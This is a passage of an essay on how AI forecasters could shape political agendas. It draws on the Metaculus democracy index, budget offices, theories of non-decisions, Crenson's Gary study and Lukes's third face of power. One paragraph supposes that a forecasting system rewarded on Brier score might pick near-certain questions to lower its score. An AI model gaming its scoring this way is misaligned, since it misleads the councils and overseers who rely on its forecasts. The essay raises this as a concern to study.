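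To write these questions, the organisers had to turn broad principles into events that a third party could check. Bright Line Watch pairs the principle that losing politicians should publicly concede with a question about whether two or more losing candidates for governor or senator in competitive races will refuse, so a single refusal would not count. Under the principle that presidents must stay within constitutional limits, one question is whether the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket will both give more than 20% odds to a major party nominating a former president who has already won two elections. The answer depends on traders' forecasts rather than on an actual nomination.

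Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* praises the project but warns of "question selector bias". Its example is a question about companies that receive government benefits after spending money on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. Scott Alexander argues that corruption through cryptocurrency has so far been a Republican speciality. Omitting the question would have biased the index in Republicans' favour, but someone who searched harder for Republican methods of corruption than for Democratic ones would also produce a biased list. Outsiders can't tell from the finished questions how hard the organisers searched on each side.

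He also doubts the index's figures for earlier years, which come from checking how many of the events had already happened in, say, 2021. People who write questions in 2025 naturally ask about the worries of 2025, so earlier years may look better than they were. He hopes a fixed list will become fairer with age, because nobody can keep adjusting it to the latest scandal. A fixed list is a sensible safeguard against manipulation, though it will also miss new threats.

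For its July 2026 survey, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists about only six of the events:

- a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court
- the removal of an opposition nominee from the ballot
- an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician
- charges against a journalist under the Espionage Act
- losing candidates' refusal to concede in the 2026 elections
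- an official order to law enforcement not to carry out a court ruling

The AI forecasters Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch covered far more of the index, including all 38 questions still open for 2027–2028. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) can therefore compare the AI systems with the Metaculus crowd, but not with the experts, on questions outside the six. AI makes such gaps easy to fill, so readers may more often find an AI forecast where no specialist has given one.

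### How wording changes the number

The AI and human forecasts agreed fairly well about 2027–2028. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For 2025–2026, it was only 0.30. Bright Line Watch attributes many of the disagreements about the earlier period to different judgments about whether past events met the criteria.

One question was whether any state would lose its existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Metaculus gave this 3% and Mantic 5%, but FutureSearch gave it 61% and Preseen 98%. Gaps that large reflect decisions about what the question's words cover, because they are hard to explain by different views of the future. Those decisions could matter a great deal to a user who sees only the percentage.

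Other differences were about future events. The AI forecasters gave a 26–42% chance that two or more losing candidates would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections, compared with 17% from Metaculus and 14% from the experts, after a correction for their past pessimism. Metaculus gave a 45% chance that an official would tell law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–2028, while the experts and the AI systems ranged from 11% to 24%.

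The forecast also depends heavily on how serious an event has to be before it counts. The experts thought there was roughly an even chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician in 2027–2028. If it did, they put the chance of charges in the first such case at 79% and the chance of a conviction by the end of 2030 at 7%. Overall, that makes the chance about 39% for charges and between 3% and 4% for a conviction. A newspaper could accurately report the chance of an announcement, charges or a conviction, and readers would form very different impressions of the danger depending on which it chose.

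The time limit has a similar effect. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 10% chance of happening within two years and a 40% chance within ten. Bright Line Watch notes that its forecasts for 2025–2026 fell partly because less of the period remained. In the harbour town, a ten-year deadline favours the port if the campus would need 15 years to grow to full size. The definition of a job matters too. Counting temporary building work favours any large project, while counting only permanent jobs on the site leaves out the port's suppliers and the campus's spin-off companies.

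Whoever writes the questions also chooses their conditions. If the port's question assumed that the national government would pay for a new road, and the campus's question did not, the comparison would be biased even if both answers were correct. Forecasters can also overlook a condition. Bright Line Watch asked them to assume that each event had occurred and then estimate what would follow, but FutureSearch did not make that assumption in its written reasoning for one answer.

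### When the AI changes the list

The AI forecasters had a small but visible effect on the index. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive position by the end of 2026. Preseen and FutureSearch put it at 100% and 99%, because they had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Metaculus then settled the question as "yes".

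FutureSearch's evidence about a government contract settled another question. The contract was for GEO Group, a company that had donated to a political group linked to the president. In a third case, the AI forecasters cited past mergers that might already count, and Metaculus cancelled the question after reviewing its wording. The criteria misstated which agencies approve mergers and relied on non-public information.

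The AI systems influenced which questions stayed open, but they did not control the agenda. People at Metaculus and Bright Line Watch could reject the systems' readings, and in four other cases Bright Line Watch found the evidence too weak to recommend settling the question. Its report did not measure whether any of the forecasts changed voters' views or officials' behaviour.

A system gets closer to agenda control when it writes the questions as well as answering them. Mantic's Shevlane says in The Straits Times that the most advanced models can now do both. This is useful because an organisation may not know which risks to ask about. But a system can write thousands of questions and a council has time to discuss perhaps ten, so the choice of those ten could matter more than any of the probabilities attached to them.

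The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasters, can also encourage them to choose poor questions. It penalises uncertainty even when the forecast probability is correct, so a system that could write its own questions and was rewarded for a low average score would do best to ask about near-certainties. Those are often the questions a council least needs to debate. Hudson's proposal to score systems against one another would remove this advantage, but only if somebody else chose the questions. It is not known whether any commercial system selects its questions this way.

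The power this gives the system depends largely on how its users treat the list. A council that asks for 50 questions and picks ten keeps most of the control, but it gives up much more if it receives ten and never asks what the system left out. Even a council that reads every question carefully may not think of an option that isn't in any of them.

### Forecasters with official force

Some governments have given forecasters a formal role in their decisions. A 1974 law created the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Members of Congress can object to a bill that breaks the budget rules, but under the same law, the House and Senate budget committees decide which estimates Congress uses to enforce those rules. The CBO does not recommend policies, although it regularly publishes options for reducing the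 deficit.

That power mattered in June 2025, when the Senate considered President Trump's tax and spending bill. Many tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year. The CBO estimated that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years if the alternative was letting the tax cuts expire, as existing law required, but would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion if the tax cuts would have continued anyway.

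Both figures were answers to reasonable questions, but the second comparison made it easier to make the tax cuts permanent. The Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority only under a special procedure, which restricts measures that add to deficits beyond the period the budget covers. Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, chose the second comparison, and the Senate upheld his choice by 53 votes to 47. The White House and some Republicans had also accused the CBO of bias, but the Senate got a more convenient number without changing the CBO's forecasts, by using a different comparison.

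The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) began work in 2010 and received its legal mandate in 2011. It normally forecasts the economy and public finances twice a year and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules. The law requires it to take account of the government's policies and forbids it to consider the effects of alternative ones. It can therefore report that a chancellor's budget misses the target, but it cannot forecast whether the opposition's budget would do better.

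Parliament strengthened the OBR's position in 2024 by requiring ministers to ask for its assessment before announcing very large tax or spending measures. The change followed the events of September 2022, when the government announced major tax cuts without an OBR forecast and the price of government bonds fell sharply.

In March 2025, the OBR forecast that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, would miss her main fiscal target for 2029–30 by £4.1 billion without new measures. Reeves announced welfare cuts and other changes that turned the shortfall into a margin of £9.9 billion, the same as the previous autumn. Even with that margin, the OBR thought the chance of meeting the target was only slightly better than even. The chancellor had chosen the target, the margin and the cuts, though critics complained that an uncertain forecast by an unelected body was driving decisions about disabled people's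 benefits. The government later abandoned many of the cuts when its own MPs rebelled.

Reeves warned of worse public finances before a budget that raised taxes. The OBR then revealed that its last forecast before those measures had shown her meeting her target by £4.2 billion. In the dispute that followed in November 2025, her opponents accused her of misleading the public, and she replied that the margin was too small. While the forecasts were private, the Treasury could decide which parts of them voters heard about.

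The government also limited the OBR to judging compliance with the fiscal rules once a year, at the budget. The OBR still produces two forecasts a year, but its March 2026 forecast contained no verdict on the rules. The International Monetary Fund had suggested such a change to make policy adjustments less frequent. The change also leaves fewer occasions when a small revision by the OBR can force a chancellor to act.

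The two offices influence decisions because laws and political promises attach consequences to their numbers, but politicians still choose most of the policies, targets and comparisons. A town council could give an AI forecaster's numbers similar force through a rule that sets minimum probabilities, and also let the forecaster choose which options to test. The forecaster would then have more control over the agenda than the OBR, which by law may consider only the government's policies.

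## Non-decisions: futures that never come up for discussion

Some of the harbour town's steelworkers want to keep a smaller steelworks open, but that option is not on the council's list. The councillors may have discussed it and voted it down, or they may never have thought of it. But if the workers wanted to propose it and the rules or the prospect of losing stopped them, the omission is a *non-decision*, the suppression of a demand or option before it reaches a decision.

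*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) says that a non-decision occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and instruments of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. Officials then discuss only "safe" issues. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed Schattschneider's phrase, the *mobilisation of bias*, for the values, rules and routines that favour some issues and keep others out. They distinguished a non-decision from a decision not to act. If councillors vote down the smaller works, for example, they have had to hear the case for it, and the workers know whom to blame.

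A non-decision is harder to distinguish from an option that nobody thought of. The Experimental Philosophy Blog notes that when an option breaks a norm, people tend not to think of it at all. For example, an academic whose work is insulted doesn't think of punching the critic. A mobilisation of bias could stop people thinking of options in the same way. But nobody in the harbour town has suggested a film studio either, probably just because nobody wants one. Bachrach and Baratz therefore looked for a grievance, even one that people had voiced only in private.

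*Power and Poverty* (1970) defined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. The definition includes cases where officials sabotage a challenge while carrying out a policy. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) objected that on this definition decision-makers seem to produce a non-decision every time they win. In one of the Baltimore examples in *Power and Poverty*, the warm support of the city's main business association for racial integration counted as a non-decision because it helped to divide moderate from militant black residents. Wolfinger's objection is fair, and the term is more useful if it covers only what happens before the point of decision.

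### How to keep a demand quiet

Jordan-Zachery (2018), in *Nondecision-Making*, lists force, the threat of sanctions, existing norms and procedures, and anticipated reactions among the forms. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes, adds the creation of new barriers and the winning over of opponents with rewards. In the harbour town, the main forms might look like this:

- **Force:** the police break up the steelworkers' meeting.
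- **Threats and rewards:** the steel company warns that it will withhold redundancy pay from anyone who campaigns, or it offers the organiser a well-paid post.
- **Existing norms:** the clerk rules the proposal out of order because the council has always discussed only fully costed plans.
- **New procedures:** the council decides that every proposal must arrive with a forecast, which the workers don't know how to commission.
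- **Anticipated defeat:** the workers expect to lose and say nothing.

Non-decisions leave the fewest traces when people keep quiet because they expect to lose. Bachrach and Baratz take their example from a study of a small American town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but the town's values were rural, few of its leaders were professionals, and it settled its business by unanimous vote. The administrators decided to keep quiet, and nobody else had made a decision about their grievances.

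People can also be wrong about what would happen if they spoke up. Bachrach and Baratz mention cases in which someone gives way and later learns that the other side never meant to punish them. Fear of how others will react can restrain the powerful too. Wolfinger points out that Springdale's village board gave in to well-supported proposals because it feared a rival list of candidates at the next election.

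### Dirty air in Gary

The best-known study of non-decisions is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail. Crenson wanted to know why some American cities took up air pollution as a political issue much later than others. After showing that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of the population could fully explain the differences, he compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

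Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Crenson concluded that for years U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep pollution from coming up as an issue, without the company doing anything. When campaigners did raise it, the executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. One campaigner thought an open fight might have achieved something. Pressure from the state and federal governments eventually did much to bring the issue forward, and even then the company influenced the content of the law while hardly taking part in the debate.

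Two cities are too few to separate the company's effect from the party's, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry stayed silent about pollution. Strong parties also generally held the issue back, because clean air gave them no specific favours to hand out. But where industry seemed powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to come up, since the party could use it to bargain with industry.

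Crenson also found that issues crowd one another out. Cities preoccupied with industrial development tended to ignore air pollution. A forecast that keeps a town talking about jobs could plausibly have a similar effect.

The study has weaknesses. People can have a reputation for power without having power. Wolfinger's notes give an example from Seattle, where a researcher who relied on reputations identified big businessmen as the city's "power structure". Most of them favoured a law to limit union power but were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal was defeated. Gary's residents may also have feared for their jobs. Lukes accepts this limit, saying his reading of the case assumes that cleaner air would not have increased unemployment. Even so, the evidence from 51 cities makes it hard to dismiss Gary as one unusual town.

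A trusted forecaster could have the same kind of effect as U.S. Steel. If everyone at the town hall assumes that it would give the smaller works a low figure, nobody will spend a few dollars to ask. The forecaster's reputation would then have settled the matter without leaving any trace in its records. This is an inference from Crenson's findings, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### Observing something that did not happen

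Critics asked how a researcher could study an event that never took place. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes at length, argued that every event has infinitely many alternatives, so somebody has to choose which ones matter. An ordinary study of decisions has a reasonable chance of finding a goal that residents openly pursued but failed to achieve. If only the researcher thinks the goal is important, the study will mostly reflect the researcher's opinions.

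Wolfinger raised a different problem. If a theory predicts that poor residents will demand better housing and they don't, either somebody's power has kept them quiet or the theory is wrong, and we can't tell which from their silence. They may also have an ordinary reason to stay quiet. The economist Mancur Olson argued that staying out of a campaign can be rational because one more person hardly changes its chances of success.

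Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, gave Bachrach and Baratz's side the unflattering name "neo-elitist" and pointed to Karl Popper's requirement that a theory be falsifiable. If winning a fight and the absence of a fight both count as evidence of business leaders' power, it is hard to say what would count against the claim that they rule.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, thought the concept of non-decisions confused covert control, in which somebody keeps an issue off the agenda, with a general mobilisation of bias, which nobody has to direct and which may even harm the people in charge. Debnam also complained that Crenson had reduced 51 communities to statistics.

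In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz granted that a non-decision is invisible but argued that researchers can observe both the grievance and the bias that holds it back. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), their reply to Debnam, they accused him of contradicting himself by saying that ordinary methods could observe non-decisions and then calling them unobservable non-events. They also conceded that they might have defined people's interests too narrowly by counting only what people consciously want.

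Lukes answers the critics more directly, arguing that even if nobody can prove that power kept an issue quiet, it doesn't follow that no power was at work. A researcher who claims that it was must give evidence of what people would otherwise have done and of how somebody or something prevented it. The Gary case offers fairly good evidence of both, since people in a similar city did act, and Crenson traced how the company's silence frustrated the campaigners.

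This reply works best when the evidence includes a grievance that people have expressed somewhere, which meets Polsby's objection. A comparison with similar people who faced less pressure helps to meet Wolfinger's objection, and his own notes cite a suggestion that comparison might identify non-events. The comparison also makes the claim falsifiable, because Crenson would have had no case if Gary had acted as early as East Chicago.

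Showing that someone held power also requires showing that they could have discovered the effects of what they did or failed to do. Debnam's requirement that inaction be intentional is too strict. Lukes contrasts a drug company that could have discovered that its product was dangerous with cigarette makers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Only the drug company exercised power over its customers. Similarly, a developer that could easily have discovered that its system always omits small firms has some power over the towns that use it, while a gap that nobody could have noticed is only bias.

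### Futures that nobody models

Climate policy provides the closest thing to a long record of forecasts that leave out possible futures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research for governments, including scenarios from models that combine the economy, energy and the climate. Many of these models calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air in 50 years' time for $200 counts as about $17 today, so a model will select that over cutting a tonne of emissions now for $50.

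Largely for this reason, the models relied heavily on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which hardly anyone was doing on a large scale. In *Duality in Climate Science* (2015), the climate scientist Kevin Anderson reported that 344 of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C assumed large-scale carbon removal. The other 56 had global emissions peaking around 2010, which had already passed.

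Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The IPCC and the Politics of Anticipation* (2017) that such pathways influence policy as well as describing possible futures. When most pathways to an agreed target include a speculative technology, they help to make it a normal part of policy, and governments may feel less pressure to cut emissions soon.

Modelers also left futures with a shrinking economy almost unexplored. In *1.5 °C Degrowth Scenarios Suggest the Need for New Mitigation Pathways* (2021), Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen pointed out that the IPCC's scenarios assumed continued economic growth. Using a simplified model of fuel, energy and emissions, they found that scenarios with a shrinking economy depended less on carbon removal and on very rapid technological change. They acknowledged that such a path would face large political obstacles, and their model was too simple to show its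 effects on jobs or public debt.

Modellers reply that their scenarios explore "what if?" questions and are not predictions or recommendations. Governments asked how the world could meet strict targets after years of delay, and the models could often meet them only by including carbon removal. The IPCC also does not run the models itself, so it can assess only what researchers have published. The range of scenarios has also widened. In 2018 the panel highlighted a pathway by Arnulf Grubler and colleagues that stays near 1.5°C by greatly reducing energy demand. It does not use the technique of burning plants for energy and burying the carbon, and its economy still grows.

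The IPCC now holds, as stated in its 2022 report, that reaching net zero will require some carbon removal, because a few sources of emissions are so hard to eliminate. The dispute is now mainly about how much removal to plan for. Researchers have begun to model shrinking economies, in Australia for example, but such studies are still rare.

The evidence that scenarios suppressed the idea of low growth is mixed when judged by the tests from the dispute over Gary. Campaigners had a grievance, having called for lower growth for decades, and many models take growth as an input, which provides a mechanism. But few governments would have adopted the idea even if many scenarios had included it, so the missing models may have made little difference. The case also fits Debnam's mobilisation of bias better than covert control, because nobody needed to forbid the research.

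An AI forecaster could leave out a future in the same way. A system that learns from past projects which ones succeed will have plenty of material on ports and very little on, say, worker-owned steelworks. If it writes the council's questions, it may never mention such steelworks.

### The same gaps in every system

A council could guard against such omissions by consulting several forecasters, but this helps only if they omit different things. Suppose each of three forecasters has a 20% chance of overlooking the smaller works. The chance that all three overlook them is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the omissions are independent, but still 20% if the forecasters always overlook the same options.

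Studies suggest that language models often omit the same things. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models requests that have no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

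Neither study tested which futures forecasters leave out, and forecasters add their own searches and corrections to the underlying model. They can also disagree sharply, as they did over some questions about American democracy, but people had already written those questions. Systems that disagree about the chance of an event may still list much the same events, and the studies of open-ended requests are more relevant to how systems draw up such lists.

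### When 2% becomes zero

A future can also drop out of discussion after the forecaster has considered it. If the forecaster gives the smaller works a 2% chance, a busy councillor may treat that as "no". Yet if 100 towns each tried something with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Even for a single town, a 2% chance may be worth an afternoon's discussion if trying would cost little and success would save a thousand jobs.

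The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasters, does little to discourage rounding small probabilities down to zero. When the true chance is 2%, a forecast of zero worsens the expected score by only 0.0004 (0.02²), so a developer could round all such figures to zero and barely notice the difference. The logarithmic score, another common measure, would discourage the practice much more strongly because its penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero.

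The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in 1979 that people either neglect very unlikely events or give them too much weight, as when they buy lottery tickets. Institutions may ignore small chances more consistently, because they need some way to shorten a list. If a town hall drops every proposal given less than a 30% chance, a proposal at 29% gets no more discussion than one at 2%.

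A low forecast can also be self-fulfilling. The smaller works might have a 2% chance if nobody campaigns for it and a 15% chance if the whole workforce does, but workers who see only the 2% may decide not to campaign.

### Giving up early

The best evidence that forecasts discourage people from acting comes from elections. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes studied this in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). Newspapers and websites had begun to report candidates' chances of winning as well as their expected share of the vote, and the two numbers can make the same race look very different. For example, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote in a two-way race has about an 87% chance of winning if the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

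In a survey experiment, people saw a race forecast as either a chance of winning or a share of the vote. Those who saw a chance of winning were more confident about who would win, and some mistook the chance for a vote share. In a separate game, players could pay a small sum to vote for their side. They voted less often when the forecast chance of winning was lopsided, but vote share forecasts had no clear effect on how often they voted.

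The researchers also looked at surveys from real elections. People who expected an easy win for one side were less likely to say they had voted. This evidence is weaker, because people who care little about politics may both expect a clear result and stay at home. Turnout in the 2020 American presidential election was the highest in more than a century, even though the leading forecasts made Joe Biden a strong favourite. Many things brought voters out that year, so this doesn't refute the experiments, but it suggests that forecasts have a small effect on turnout compared with other influences.

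The experiments show that people do less for a cause once a forecast has made the result seem settled. Staying at home on election day doesn't count as a non-decision, because the election takes place anyway. But the effect could be greater before a campaign begins, when a candidate who never stands, or a union that never drafts its plan, removes an option from everyone else's choice. None of these experiments measured the effect at that stage, where it would be harder to detect.

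The steelworkers may have stayed silent because they saw a low forecast, because they assumed one was coming, or because they judged the council correctly without any forecast. The forecaster would have contributed only in the first two cases. If the silence lasts for years, people may also stop wanting things they no longer ask for. John Gaventa studied this effect in an Appalachian valley.

### How to audit a forecaster for missing futures

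An auditor could begin by collecting demands from people rather than from the forecaster. In the harbour town, that would mean interviewing steelworkers and tenants in private, reading union minutes and rejected petitions, and finding out what other towns did with old steelworks. The auditor should finish this list before looking at the forecaster's, so that the forecaster's options don't influence it. The list will still miss demands that people are too frightened to mention or that nobody has put into words.

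The next step is to find where each demand dropped out. The developer would need to keep a record of every question the system drafted or discarded, and the council a record of every proposal it received. These records could show that the system never generated the smaller works, that it generated them but ranked them 40th, or that it gave them a forecast of 12% and a town hall rule excluded them. Each case would need a different remedy. But if the workers never approached the council and nobody asked the system, neither record would contain the demand, and the auditor would have to go back to the interviews.

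Repeated trials can measure how often a system omits an option. If the auditor asks 100 separate times what the town could do with the site and the smaller works never appears, the system probably suggests it less than 3% of the time. An option with a 3% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 100 only about 5% of the time. The auditor can then change the wording, the sources or the underlying model to see which change makes the option appear. If the smaller works is missing from answers to "How could the town create 1,000 jobs?" but appears in answers to "How could the town keep its steelworkers employed?", the wording of the council's question probably caused the omission.

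Such trials show what the system does. To learn whether it changes what people discuss, the auditor needs a comparison like Crenson's. Suppose the town holds 40 neighbourhood meetings about the site and presents the forecasts at 20 of them, chosen at random, before residents suggest options. If the smaller works comes up at four of those meetings and at 12 of the others, the forecasts have probably kept some people from suggesting it. The gap might be smaller in towns where residents already know roughly what the system would predict. And if every town has relied on similar systems for years, the auditor may find no unaffected group to use for comparison.

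Even a clear result would not show that the town should have chosen the smaller works, or that anyone meant to suppress that option. Showing that somebody held power would require more evidence, such as a memo warning the developer that its system overlooks small employers.

No audit can certify that a forecaster has left nothing out, because, as Polsby said, the alternatives are endless. It can at most check whether the forecaster has covered a list of demands that somebody had a reason to draw up. If auditors have a language model draw up that list, the model might well omit the same futures as the forecaster, but they will be tempted to use one because it would take minutes and cost almost nothing.

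## The third face: wanting only what seems possible

A steelworker may want a smaller works but keep quiet because they expect the harbour town's council to reject it. After ten years, the worker may have stopped wanting it. A researcher who then looked for a suppressed grievance would find none.

Lukes's third face of power covers such cases if somebody's power helped change what the worker wanted. A forecaster could contribute to this change without arguing for anything, because people sometimes stop wanting what they think they cannot have. The evidence for this tendency is suggestive but thin. The tendency is also easy to confuse with sensibly giving up a plan after learning that it will fail.

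### Lukes's argument

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, an enlarged edition of the 1974 book, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People can get others to comply by shaping what they believe and want, as well as by defeating them or keeping their demands off the agenda.
2. When this works, the others have no grievance, so there is no conflict to observe.
3. People can have interests that they do not recognise.
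4. So people's consent does not show that nobody is using power against their interests.

The first premise is the least controversial. Lukes takes some of his support for it from Dahl, whose history of New Haven describes a populace that accepted an early elite's right to govern. Dahl wrote that leaders both respond to voters' preferences and shape them. Schools, newspapers and control over information can all shape preferences without anything like brainwashing.

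Lukes aimed the second premise at Bachrach and Baratz, who held that researchers who find no open or hidden grievance must presume that people really agree. He replied that this rules out a manipulated consensus by definition. He concluded only that consent does not show whether power is at work, and that anyone who claims that power is present needs the same kinds of evidence as in the Gary case.

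Lukes argues that people may accept their place in the existing order because they cannot imagine an alternative, because they think the order is natural and unchangeable, or because they value it as divinely ordained and beneficial. The first two are beliefs about what is possible, and forecasts can change such beliefs directly.

### Who decides what people's real interests are?

Most critics have attacked the third premise. Polsby objected that if researchers can assign "real" interests to a class, they can accuse any member who disagrees of false consciousness, and no evidence could prove the researchers wrong. Communist parties had made such claims on behalf of workers for decades.

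Lukes answered in 1974 that the people concerned must decide, by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy" in which they are free of the power in question. The political theorist William Connolly had proposed a similar test, by which one policy is more in your interest than another if you would choose its results after experiencing the results of both.

Ted Benton replied in 1981 that an observer still has to guess what people would choose in conditions that may never exist. It is unclear how much of the power over people must be removed before their choices count, or why choices made in those conditions should count for more than others. People raised in a very different society might also be so unlike us that their wishes would tell us little about anyone alive now.

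The best evidence against Benton comes from people whose circumstances actually changed. Lukes cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members soon stopped admiring traditions of deference they had once thought good. In 1956 many members of India's lowest castes converted to Buddhism together, led by B. R. Ambedkar, which suggests that they had accepted their place in the Hindu order less fully than outsiders might have assumed. But a group's organisers can also put pressure on its members, and Lukes accepts that this has to be ruled out in such cases.

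By 2005 Lukes thought he had been wrong to define power as affecting people against their interests, since the powerful can also serve the interests of others. He had also written as if each side had a single set of interests, when people have many that conflict. A devout Christian who refuses life-saving treatment has an interest in staying alive and another in obeying God. Lukes now held that there is no definitive list of real interests, and that what counts as one depends on what the researcher is trying to explain.

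Lukes kept the idea of false consciousness but redefined it as the result of a power to mislead that never works completely. People may see through a norm and still follow it. The philosopher Susan Bordo gives the example of women who diet or have cosmetic surgery because they know exactly what their culture rewards. In the 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes adds that the faces of power affect one another. Censorship may first make people avoid a subject out of fear, and they may later come to believe in the limits it set.

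These revisions make the theory more believable but harder to apply. If real interests depend on the researcher's purpose, two researchers could agree on every fact about the steelworkers and still disagree about whether anyone had harmed them. It therefore seems wiser to find out whether a forecast changed what people wanted before asking whether it harmed them.

### Dissent behind the scenes

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott made a different objection in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He argued that the powerless usually know their own interests and hide their dissent because showing it is dangerous. He studied slaves, serfs, peasants and members of the lowest castes, and found criticism of their masters in songs, jokes, folk tales and private talk. In public they performed respect, which a historian who read only the public record would mistake for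 consent.

Scott distinguished two versions of the theory he was attacking. In the "thick" version, people come to believe in the values that justify their low position. In the "thin" version, they only come to believe that it is inevitable and resign themselves to it. He rejected both for the societies he studied, pointing out that slaves and peasants often rebelled although they almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they overestimated them.

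Lukes replies that Scott's cases all involve open coercion, which people may resent more than subtler pressure. Scott also tends to assume that obedience is a tactic unless proven otherwise, which assumes what he needs to show. A person might resent a landlord's demands and still think landlords are a fact of nature.

An AI forecaster would mainly produce Scott's thin version, since people told that change has a 2% chance learn that the existing order is likely to last but get no reason to approve of it. Scott's point about rebellions is also more troubling for forecasting than for Lukes. If people have often rebelled because they overestimated their chances, an accurate forecaster could have prevented some rebellions by correcting them. That might have saved many lives, but it might also have delayed or prevented some reforms that followed from failed revolts.

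### A valley that one company owned

The best-known attempt to document the third face is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A London company, the American Association, owned about 85% of the land there, some 50,000 acres. According to Facing South's *In Appalachia*, more than 2.2 million tons of coal left the company's land each year, mostly for two electricity companies. The valley's residents were poor, often unemployed, and at risk of black lung disease and mining accidents.

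Gaventa wanted to know why there was so little protest in a place where an outsider would expect a revolt. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018) looks back on the answer. The quiet could be explained only by looking across decades, during which the company's control of land and minerals had brought some issues and voices into politics and shut out others. At the extreme, people came to accept and even defend an unjust state of affairs.

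In the book, the three faces build on one another. People who lose open fights learn to expect defeat and stop raising demands. Over time, they may become fatalistic or blame themselves for their poverty, and they get little practice in the political argument that might change their minds. All of this makes another defeat more likely.

Fear is an obvious rival explanation. The valley had a history of violent union struggles, and in 1969 killers hired on behalf of the miners' union president murdered Jock Yablonski, who had run against him as a reformer. A miner who stayed silent after that might have wanted reform as much as ever. An observer cannot tell from silence alone whether people have stopped wanting change or are afraid to demand it. A sudden protest once the danger has passed does not settle the question either, because people may have wanted change all along or begun to want it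 only when they became freer.

Scott thought that Gaventa had missed hidden resistance, and Gaventa came to see this as one of the most useful criticisms of the book. Two large community organisations later grew out of small groups in this region of tight corporate control. Both began by researching who owned the land, and they fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Yet in 2016 about 80% of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump, which some commentators took as proof of a passive or backward culture. Gaventa argues that both stories are true and that studies of presidential elections miss the local organising.

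The last mines in the area closed in 2020. Gaventa and Schwartzman returned to the valley to study what followed, and in *Power and Just Transitions* (2026) they report new forms of power alongside the old ones.

The valley shows that people can keep expecting to lose after any particular defeat is over, but its residents learned to expect this from experience. People who had never fought at all could come to expect defeat because of a forecast. A percentage on a screen probably wouldn't be as convincing as watching your father lose a strike, though it might come closer if the forecaster had been right about everything else for years.

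### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described how expectations might change what people want. The title comes from Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*, a want that has shrunk to fit what the person believes is available. The person does not choose this change. Elster contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, and with changing one's mind through learning or experience.

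Lukes quotes an example from Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Women were worse off than men in health and nutrition, but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. When the survey asked specifically about indifferent health, 45.6% of the widowers reported it and none of the widows did. Some of the widows may have thought it improper to complain, as Scott would point out, but it is hard to believe that none of them felt unwell.

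Elster doubted that rulers could produce adaptive preferences on purpose. He thought resignation could come about only as a by-product of doing something else, and that aiming for it would fail, much as trying hard to fall asleep does. Lukes answers that Elster never shows why nobody could induce resignation deliberately, and that power can work without anyone intending it to.

Lukes has the stronger argument about forecasts. A forecaster can lower the steelworkers' estimate of the chance openly and in good faith, and the process that Elster describes may then make them resigned without anyone having to do so directly.

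### Does a low chance make people want something less?

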